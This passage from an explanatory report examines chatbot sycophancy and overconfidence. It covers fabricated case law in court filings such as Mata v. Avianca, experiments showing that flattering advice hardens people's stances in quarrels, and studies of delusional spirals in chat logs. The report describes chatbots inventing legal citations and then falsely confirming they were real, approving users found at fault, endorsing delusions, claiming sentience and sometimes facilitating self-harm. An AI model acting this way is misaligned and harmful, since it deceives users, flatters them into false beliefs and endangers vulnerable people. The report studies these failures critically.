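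OpenAI replied to the Wan lawsuit that newer models recognise urgent cases better. The experiments give this some support, since GPT-5.6 Luna resisted false diagnoses better than most of the models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested. But it still changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations with a patient who insisted on a near-miss diagnosis. Improvements in newer models also don't rebut a claim about what an earlier version did.

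### Trivial and serious questions compared

None of these experiments set out to measure whether the same model gives in more or less often when the answer matters. Chen and colleagues come closest, having tested their two fine-tuned models and the original versions on singers, writers and places as well as cancer drugs. In every subject, the requests treated two names for one thing as if they were different things. A harmless one might ask why Mark Twain was a better novelist than Samuel Clemens. They report a similar pattern across the subjects, with the original models mostly complying and the fine-tuned ones mostly refusing.

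This suggests that the habit does not depend on the stakes, and that training on a serious subject can improve answers on trivial ones. But the comparison covers two small models from 2024, and the researchers designed it to test whether their training carried over. The emergency scenarios offer weaker evidence that the stakes do matter, since the models were firmer about opioids than about scans. If Peng and colleagues' proposed explanation is right, models are careful about notorious dangers, which are not always the greatest ones. In the experiment that trained models to be warm, telling the model how much depended on the answer did not affect the extra errors.

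To test whether the subject matters, researchers could choose facts about films and facts about drug doses that a model gets right equally often when asked neutrally. They could then have the same user object in the same words and score the replies by the same rule, so that any remaining difference would come from the subject. The published rates can't isolate that difference because the questions, the pressure and the scoring change from one experiment to the next. GPT-OSS-120B's two results show how much those choices matter.

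Without such a test, a low rate of flattery in casual chat is poor evidence that a model is safe for medical use, and a high rate in a medical benchmark is equally poor evidence of how often the model flatters people in casual chat. The missing figure matters less for judging harm, because a medical error can do far more damage. In the invented example of film tips and medication answers, a wrong tip cost $5 and a wrong dose $50,000. Even if a model gave in to users only a tenth as often about doses as about films, and users acted on the answers equally often, the expected loss per question would still be a thousand times higher for doses.

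## Whether human checks catch fabricated case law

If trained professionals can make a faulty chatbot safe anywhere, they should be able to do it in court. Few people who ask a chatbot about their health have anyone to check the answer, but several people should check a legal filing. The lawyer who signs it has a duty to verify its legal arguments, the opposing lawyer gains by exposing a mistake, and the judge reads what both of them wrote. Fabricated cases are also unusually easy to detect, because a citation gives the volume and page where a decision appears. Anyone with a legal database can find out within minutes whether the decision exists.

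Since 2023, lawyers, people representing themselves and several judges have included fabricated decisions in court documents. Whether this discredits human checks depends on who caught the fabrications, how soon, and how many remain undetected.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. His lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

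In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) used the lawyers' testimony and a log of the chat to reconstruct what happened. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had about 30 years' experience, but he said it was all in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was "like a super search engine".

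Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. It described the law in general terms, said that the answer depended on the country where the passenger sued, and then asserted that the deadline is paused, without citing any cases. Schwartz next asked for case law supporting the argument, for specific holdings, and for more cases. According to Castel, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

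Six of the decisions did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed three real appeals judges and discussed the point Schwartz needed, but its docket number and citation belonged to other cases. The text also made no sense when read through, since it opened with a claim over one man's death and then described a different man whom the airline had refused to let board. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

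Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. At some point before his last submission to the court, he searched for *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or difficult to get, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make one up.

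Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to tell the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel also searched for them, then ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce copies. In late April they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in the standard databases. In May he implied that these answers had misled him before he submitted the cases, but in June he said he had asked only after the court threatened LoDuca with sanctions, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Castel counted the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. ChatGPT's answers may have played no part in the filing, but they do show that asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer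 is a poor check.

Agreement and overconfidence both contributed to the result. ChatGPT's first reply accepted Schwartz's argument but cited nothing, so he had nothing to put in a brief. He could use the invented decisions only because they supported him and looked complete. ChatGPT's later assurance that the cases were real shows overconfidence more clearly than flattery, since a chatbot that deferred to his doubts would have conceded that they were fake.

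Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had attached to an invented opinion. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the mistake when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases. He said the fake opinions had wasted Avianca's and the court's time and deprived the client of arguments based on real decisions. He also feared that someone might one day defy a genuine ruling by claiming to doubt that it was real.

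Castel attached *Varghese* to his opinion as a warning, which briefly spread the fabrication. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both loaded the full text of the fake case, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days both databases replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in an opinion disciplining a different lawyer.

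### Why the invented cases favour the user

Judges have since suggested that AI tools are more likely to invent authorities when few or no real ones satisfy the request. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, an appeal about a fireworks show, Judge John K. Bush (2026) quoted earlier decisions making this point and gave the example of a lawyer who asks for a citation to support an unsupported principle. The requests about Tylenol and acetaminophen that Chen and colleagues sent to chatbots were similar. In both cases, the user asks for support for something untrue, and a chatbot that complies has to make that support up.

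The judges offered an explanation but had not measured how often it holds. Court filings could not settle the question, because a lawyer would have no reason to file an invented decision that hurt the client. So even if chatbots invented cases for both sides equally often, the ones that reached a court would favour the person who asked. The log in *Mata* is better evidence than the filings because it shows ChatGPT's reply to each request, including the first reply, which cited no cases.

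### Larger penalties

In December 2025, a federal magistrate judge, Mark Clarke, ordered two lawyers to pay about $110,000 in fines and legal fees in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family's dispute over a winery, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The other side's lawyers found 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations in the two lawyers' three briefs. In what Clarke called an attempted cover-up, the pair's lead lawyer then removed the false material and refiled the argument, but the new version still misstated the law.

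Clarke also dismissed the suit for good, ending a claim for $12 million. He held the plaintiff partly responsible because the defendants said she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and her lawyers offered no evidence against this. The second lawyer, who was involved because the first had no Oregon licence, had to pay $14,000. He told a newspaper that he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a state bar's account for its members, notes that the court considered both the conduct and the penalties extreme.

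In *Whiting*, the appeals judges themselves noticed on their first review of the briefs that some of the cited cases did not exist. They eventually counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, leaving out anything that could be a typo. They ordered the two lawyers to supply every authority, say whether they had used AI and explain how they had checked the citations. The lawyers refused and called the order void. The judges fined each of them $15,000 and made them pay the other side's legal fees and double costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. The court required lawyers to personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source.

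Bush added that some legitimate case law might have supported the appeal, which the court rejected. American judges mostly decide cases on the arguments the parties make and don't look for better ones, so a judge who strikes out a fake citation is unlikely to replace it with the real case the client needed.

Penalties have not risen steadily. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* after concluding that she had used AI to write most or all of a reply brief and had not checked it.

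| Case | Penalty | What the lawyers did when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, June 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm | Submitted excerpts of the invented decisions |
| *Couvrette*, December 2025 | About $110,000 from two lawyers; suit dismissed | Removed the false material and filed again |
| *Fletcher*, February 2026 | $2,500 from one lawyer | Gave the court an account it found less than forthcoming |
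| *Whiting*, March 2026 | $15,000 from each of two lawyers, plus the other side's fees and double costs | Called the court's order void |

In all four cases the judges objected to the lawyers' response as well as to the original mistake, so these penalties are a poor guide to what a lawyer who admitted the mistake at once would face. Some judges impose no penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer who had filed false citations to take care, though a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

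A penalty also comes after the other side has had to expose the fabrication. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that an Alabama judge reprimanded a lawyer whose unsupported arguments had diverted "time, money, and attention" from a bankrupt hospital's attempt to recover. Detection doesn't always stop a lawyer from citing invented cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which opposing counsel found six invented cases in the opening brief. The lawyer called them formatting errors and cited more, bringing the total to 23.

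Not everyone hears about the penalties. Nearly three years after *Mata*, a party in the Oregon Supreme Court case *Aldridge v. Tussing* (2026) said he had used AI to write his response and had not known that it could invent authorities. The court struck out the response and sanctioned him. In a separate case, it dismissed a petition over AI-generated falsehoods (Buckley, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*).

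### Fabrications in judges' orders

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the suit, quoted words the law did not contain and relied on statements from people who did not exist or had never taken part. Lawyers on both sides noticed, and he replaced the order.

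Judge Wingate explained the mistake in a letter that October, after a senator complained. Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025) quotes the letter, in which he said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. His staff normally put every draft through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but someone had filed an early draft by mistake. In future, a second clerk would review each draft, and the staff would print out every cited case.

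The replacement order also cited a decision that does not exist. Wingate later issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the order, including the fake citation. HotAir's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan commentary that reprints parts of the appeal ruling, shows that the fake citation came to light only at oral argument before the Fifth Circuit. By then the judge, the state's lawyers and a Senate committee had all had reason to check the case for errors.

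On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. The appeals judges described "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications", according to passages in National Law Review's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026). They also rejected Wingate's reading of the law, so they might have overturned the injunction even without the fabrications. Wingate had maintained that the errors were clerical and did not affect his reasoning, according to the law firm Dechert's newsletter *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

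Other judges have made similar mistakes. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in 2025 because it contained made-up citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) attributes the errors to an intern in his chambers and a law clerk in Wingate's. Dechert reports that an Oklahoma judge admitted using ChatGPT for research and citing two nonexistent cases in an order.

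*It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes a Georgia divorce in which the trial court issued an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted and that rested on apparently fake citations. Overworked judges often let lawyers draft orders. An appeals court vacated this one, but it would have stood if the wife had been unable to afford an appeal.

In most of these cases, someone had a duty to check and assumed that someone else already had. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, and the Georgia judge relied on the husband's lawyer. Schwartz assumed that ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere. Adding another reviewer helps only if that person looks up the citations, as Wingate's new rule about printing them would require. Similarly, in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring lawyers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and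 the citations are accurate.

### Charlotin's count

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, began collecting these cases in April 2025 to find out whether they were a real problem, and had found 2,334 by November 2026. He told Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain, but it includes dozens of other countries.

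Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI. It excludes fake citations with no link to AI and cases with only an opponent's accusation, though it includes some judicial decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The entries contain occasional mistakes. For an analysis published with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025), a researcher started with 117 entries about American lawyers and removed three, because two concerned people who had represented themselves and one was a duplicate.

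*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, divides an earlier count of 955 American cases by the roughly 40 million filed in the United States since the start of 2023, which gives about one in 41,000. This supports Charlotin's view that the problem is small relative to the work of the courts. It doesn't show how often lawyers who use chatbots file fabrications, because the 40 million include all the cases in which nobody used one. Clio also warns that the count covers only fabrications that someone caught.

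#### Why the count is not an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how often people used AI for legal work and how often it gave them something false. Charlotin's count provides neither. It omits fabrications that lawyers found by checking and deleted before filing, as well as those that nobody noticed after filing. It also omits cases where an opponent noticed but the judge ignored the matter or mentioned it only in passing.

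The count is therefore compatible with very different totals. The 2,334 known cases imply about 2,460 in all if courts detect and report 95% of the fabrications in filings, but more than 23,000 if they detect and report 10%. UNC Law Library notes the same limit in the cases it reviewed, which involve only people who "got caught", and only where a court reported it.

Even the known American cases are hard to count. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database listed 1,058, while Lexis had attached warnings to 889 and Westlaw to 797.

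#### Whether the cases are declining

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, which is plausible because invented citations are among the easier errors for software to detect. If he is right, changes to the technology may have reduced the problem more than three years of sanctions did.

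The recent figures will probably rise, because finding and recording a decision takes time. On 17 May 2026 the database held 1,455 cases, but the November totals imply that it should have held about 1,630, assuming that the quarterly figures go by decision date and that courts decided the second quarter's cases at an even pace. The gap of about 175 cases is roughly twice the drop in cases between the first and third quarters. The fourth-quarter figure also covers only 54 of 92 days, and at the same pace the full quarter would reach about 200.

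The decisions also lag behind the filings. Castel ruled less than four months after the brief in *Mata*, but the Fifth Circuit took 15 months to rule on the Mississippi order. Fabrications that lawyers filed in the autumn of 2026 may not appear in any count until 2027. Even if the decline is real, it may reflect how people used chatbots in early 2026 more than how they use them now.

False quotations and misdescribed real cases may be harder to spot than invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) calls such errors difficult to discover.

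### Research tools made for lawyers

Legal publishers sell AI tools that retrieve documents from a database and then write an answer based on them. This should make fabrication rarer than in a chatbot that answers from its training alone. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, *Hallucination Free?*, which found that leading tools of this kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The figures are at least a year old, and newer tools may do better.

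At those rates, a lawyer could not safely check only a sample of the answers. If errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions of a tool with a 17% error rate would have an 84% chance of receiving at least one faulty answer (1 − 0.83^10). With a 33% error rate, the chance would be 98%.

The number of known cases is low compared with these rates, and there are two possible explanations. Lawyers may correct most of the errors before filing, in which case the duty to verify works far better than the headlines suggest. Or many errors may reach the courts unnoticed, especially those less obvious than a nonexistent case. Researchers could test these explanations by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, including those that no opponent or judge has questioned.

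### Who the checks protect

These cases offer much support for the view that the danger lies in the setting. In *Mata* and *Couvrette* the opposing lawyers exposed the fabrications, and in *Whiting* the judges did so before deciding the appeal. The losses were mainly money, time and reputation, and the courts could undo the worst results, as they did in Georgia and Mississippi. A patient who stops a necessary medicine on a chatbot's advice may have no such remedy.

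In these cases, the other safeguards build on the lawyers' own duty to verify citations, and that check failed every time a fabrication reached a filing. It failed among experienced lawyers who could have looked up a citation for free. The later checks mostly worked, but at other people's expense, which the fees in *Couvrette* suggest can be high. If ChatGPT had replied to Schwartz that it could not identify any such cases, Avianca's lawyers and the judge would not have had to search for them.

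The later checks also do little for the person who relied on the chatbot. A pharmacist who stops a wrong dose protects the patient, but in a lawsuit the person most likely to catch the error is the user's opponent, who will use it against them. A client whose lawyer cites fake cases may also lose the benefit of the real cases cited, and Couvrette lost her whole suit.

This matters most for people without lawyers. According to UNC Law Library, they account for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database. The federal rule that makes lawyers answerable for their legal arguments applies to them too, but they usually have no training in judging legal arguments and no subscription to a legal database. The opposing lawyers or the judge may catch the fabrication, but by then the litigant has filed it and may be fined or lose their petition.

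Much legal advice from chatbots never reaches a court. A tenant may ask whether a landlord can evict her, receive a confident wrong answer and move out. A worker may accept a poor settlement because a chatbot assured him that his claim was weak. Their opponents have no reason to correct them and no judge sees the advice, so these errors cannot appear in Charlotin's database.

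## Whether ordinary conversation is harmless

Most conversations with chatbots don't involve drug doses or court filings. People ask whether they were unfair to a sister, talk through a bad week or try out a theory. Those who call flattery a minor fault mostly have these conversations in mind, since a misplaced compliment seems harmless and the user can always ask someone else. Researchers have tested this assumption on people with everyday quarrels and read the chat logs of people who came to hold false beliefs.

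### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 models approved of what a user had done. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and seven open models. The researchers gave them 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as lying about when a document was sent. In all 2,000 quarrels, Reddit's voters had judged that the poster was in the wrong.

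On the general requests, people approved of the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%. The models sided with 51% of the Reddit posters whom the voters had found at fault, and they approved of the harmful conduct 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, not a ratio. On the general requests, the models approved more than twice as often as people. The 47 is the models' own rate, because the paper gives no human rate for the harmful conduct. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues gave the headline figure as 50% and reported only two experiments with 1,604 people, so older accounts of the study contain different numbers.

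Sycophancy persists in newer models. In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same three kinds of question to general models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found significant problems with it.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how approval affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's conduct. In one of these experiments, the researchers also varied the tone of the reply, from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like. In the other, they told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own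 and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or frank.

Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who received approval and those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
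|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use. There, willingness to make peace fell from roughly 5 to 4.5, so the average participant still leaned towards repairing the relationship. The 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from 0.22 to 0.75 points.

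In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain the difference.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, reported 6–9% more trust in the model, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". These were ordinary adults with everyday quarrels, and training on users' ratings rewards the kind of reply they preferred.

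Neither the reply's tone nor its stated source changed participants' judgements of the quarrel. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much, so Europe's rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI would probably not protect users from this effect. The result for tone also qualifies the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training for warmth makes models less accurate. When Cheng and colleagues changed only the style and kept the verdict the same, a cool approving reply was as persuasive as a warm one. Removing a chatbot's gushing language without changing its verdicts would therefore do very little to reduce the effect.

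Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral group. They compared approval with disapproval, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. The results show that a flattering adviser leaves people more sure of themselves than a frank one does, but they don't show that it leaves people worse off than having no adviser.

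The study also can't show whether the effects last. Participants stated their intentions immediately after one exchange, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or whether the friendship suffered. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in response, describes the result as a causal link to "downstream human behavior", which is more than the study measured. The effect might fade by the next morning, or it might build up in someone who consults a chatbot after every argument. The researchers also chose fairly mild conflicts to avoid distressing participants, so the size of the effect in a failing marriage is unknown.

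Even with these limits, the findings weaken the idea that mistakes in casual chat correct themselves. A user who leaves the conversation satisfied has no reason to complain. The friend who never receives an apology is also harmed, but has never seen the conversation and probably doesn't know that a chatbot was involved.

### How a delusion grows in conversation

American psychiatry's diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some volunteered through a survey and others came through the Human Line Project. Nine people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel,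 and nine had long discussions about whether the AI was sentient. One of the 19 died by suicide.

Some of these conversations began innocently. One person started by using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. The logs and other studies suggest how a belief can grow from such a start:

1. The user voices a suspicion or a hope, perhaps as a question. At this stage it may look harmless to both the user and the model.
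2. The chatbot treats the idea as plausible and adds to it. Moore and colleagues often saw it restate what the user had said, extend it, and then tell the user that they were unique and that the idea had grand implications. It ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of its messages.
3. The user returns with more and counts the earlier reply as confirmation. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe users who came to see social media activity, technical glitches and coincidences of timing as signs of a conspiracy, while the model replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".
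4. The earlier exchanges shape the next reply. A chatbot writes each answer from the conversation so far, which now includes its own confirmations. Memory features can carry the belief into later conversations. Some users in the logs did this by hand, pasting a saved message into each new chat to bring back "their" chatbot.

Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, divide the process into four phases: someone who may be lonely or anxious uses a chatbot in ordinary ways, starts looking for patterns, becomes more fixed in a belief while withdrawing from other people, and then acts on it. They draw on psychiatrists who compare the result to a *folie à deux*, a delusion shared by two people, though here one of the two is a chatbot.

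A chatbot's agreement can mislead even someone who reasons correctly. Suppose a man is 1% sure that his neighbours are spying on him, and he assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. Each agreement then doubles the odds, so he is 56% sure after seven agreements and 91% sure after ten. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, his assumption is false, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still be only 1% sure. In a 2026 simulation study that Moore and colleagues cite, Kartik Chandra and colleagues argue that sycophantic chatbots can cause delusional spirals even in users who weigh evidence perfectly.

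Affection may keep users talking. After a user in the logs expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The researchers can't tell whether affection prolonged the conversations or long conversations encouraged affection.

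The chatbots did not respond reliably to people in crisis. Moore and colleagues manually checked 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. How often they encouraged it is uncertain, because the paper gives both 17% and one-third.

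The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs. The researchers had no comparison group of unharmed users, so some of the behaviours they counted may be equally common in ordinary chats. For example, 36.3% of the chatbots' messages restated what the user had said, which good listeners also do. A language model identified the behaviours, and it agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample.

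### Tests with scripted and real conversations

To compare models under the same conditions, Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns, in which a user moves through the four phases towards self-harm, financial ruin, isolation or another danger. In eight, the user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly. In the other eight, the user starts the same way but disguises the plan as a reasonable request. A second model scored each reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for agreeing with or elaborating on it.

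The eight models averaged 0.91 for confirming delusions, where 1 means continuing the conversation without confirming or denying the belief and lower scores are better. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 0.26, followed by GPT-5 at 0.42. GPT-4o scored 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. The models urged the user to seek help in only about a third of the turns where it was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. They did worse when the user disguised a harmful plan. Models that confirmed delusions also tended to help with harmful plans (the two scores had a correlation of 0.77).

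The scripts set the user's messages in advance, so the user's delusion deepens even when the model challenges it. The scores therefore measure how models respond to a worsening delusion, not whether the models make it worse.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations instead. They took 589 stretches, averaging about 19 messages each, from the logs of 18 users. At each user message, they gave a different model the conversation so far and had it write the next reply. They never put the new reply back into the conversation, so the user's later messages still responded to the original chatbot. GPT-5.1 judged the replies for 16 behaviours, in five groups.

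| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The original chatbots, most of which were GPT-4o, are an unfair baseline. The researchers chose these stretches because the chatbots had shown the behaviours in them, so almost any rerun would look better. Comparing the two reruns is fairer. In those, GPT-5.4 produced delusional content less than a third as often as GPT-4o, which adds to the evidence that OpenAI's newer models are safer.

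Size, release date and extra reasoning did not reliably predict which model was safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1% of replies, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo endorsed fewer delusions than GPT-4o.

Harmful replies were also more common in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 more messages of a user's history before the test, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Every 100 additional messages raised the rate of delusional content by about four percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often earlier replies had contained it.

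This seems to contradict Nicholls and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the history grew. They used a single simulated conversation, in which the user's decline may have been easier for a model to recognise than in the real histories. In either case, a company that tests only short exchanges will learn little about how its chatbot responds to a user who has been talking to it for months.

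### How many people show the signs

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health emergency in a given week. Earlier that month Sam Altman had said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* cites. Multiplying the percentages by that number gives the following totals.

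| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The figure of about a million people a week comes from the second row, which concerns suicide. About half as many users showed signs of psychosis or mania. The last row also comes to more than a million, but it concerns attachment, which is not an emergency in itself. The totals can't be added together because OpenAI says some users show more than one sign.

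All three rows count signs in conversations, not harms that ChatGPT caused. The second row includes anyone who tells ChatGPT about a plan for suicide, whether it replies with a helpline number or with encouragement. OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 includes anyone whose messages suggested psychosis or mania, whatever they were asking about, though Windows Central described them as users "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help". OpenAI also points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so it will appear in many conversations on a service with this many users.

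Some of the flagged users may not have been ill. OpenAI says it has to accept false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases, as in screening for a rare disease. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 400,000 of the 800 million users have symptoms. The detector finds 80% of them (320,000 people) and wrongly flags only 0.03% of everyone else (about 240,000). The total is again about 560,000, but more than two-fifths of those people are well, and the detector has missed 80,000 people with symptoms.

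Counting the harms would also require knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly to these users. OpenAI reported cutting undesirable replies by 65–80%, but did not publish the rates before or after. It did publish failure rates on its test conversations, but its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says these are not representative of ordinary use, because the company built the tests from cases its models handled poorly. Clinicians also don't always agree on what a bad reply is. Those who rated replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71–77% of the time.

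The study of conversations with Claude came closer to measuring the effect of the replies. Sharma and McCain of Anthropic and two outside researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations, so the researchers did not have to read users' messages. In 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,140, the models found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In 0.048%, or about 720, they found signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. The researchers regard the second figure as a lower bound because people rarely return to a chatbot to report what they did.

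These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. The rates are per conversation, whereas OpenAI counted users, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly.

Claude most often risked distorting reality through flattery, by validating what the user already believed. The next most common problem was overconfidence, in the form of unjustified precision about things nobody could know. Fabrication was less common. Most of the patterns the researchers identified grew worse as a conversation went on.

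The study also found that the risk varied by subject. The researchers combined the potential for distorted beliefs with two related risks, that users hand over their moral judgements and that they hand over personal decisions. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. Someone who judged Claude by its work on code would therefore see little of the problem, which was most common in personal subjects, where no second professional reads the answer.

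Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is consistent with how participants responded in the experiments on quarrels. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, users may have come to trust it with more personal matters, or different people may have been leaving feedback.

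### Whether chatbots cause the illness

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this evidence and still doubt that chatbots make people ill. "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, and Au Yeung and colleagues, who use the term, acknowledge that it has no agreed definition or diagnostic criteria. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis usually also involves hallucinations, disorganised thinking or difficulty functioning, and a chat log can't establish any of these.

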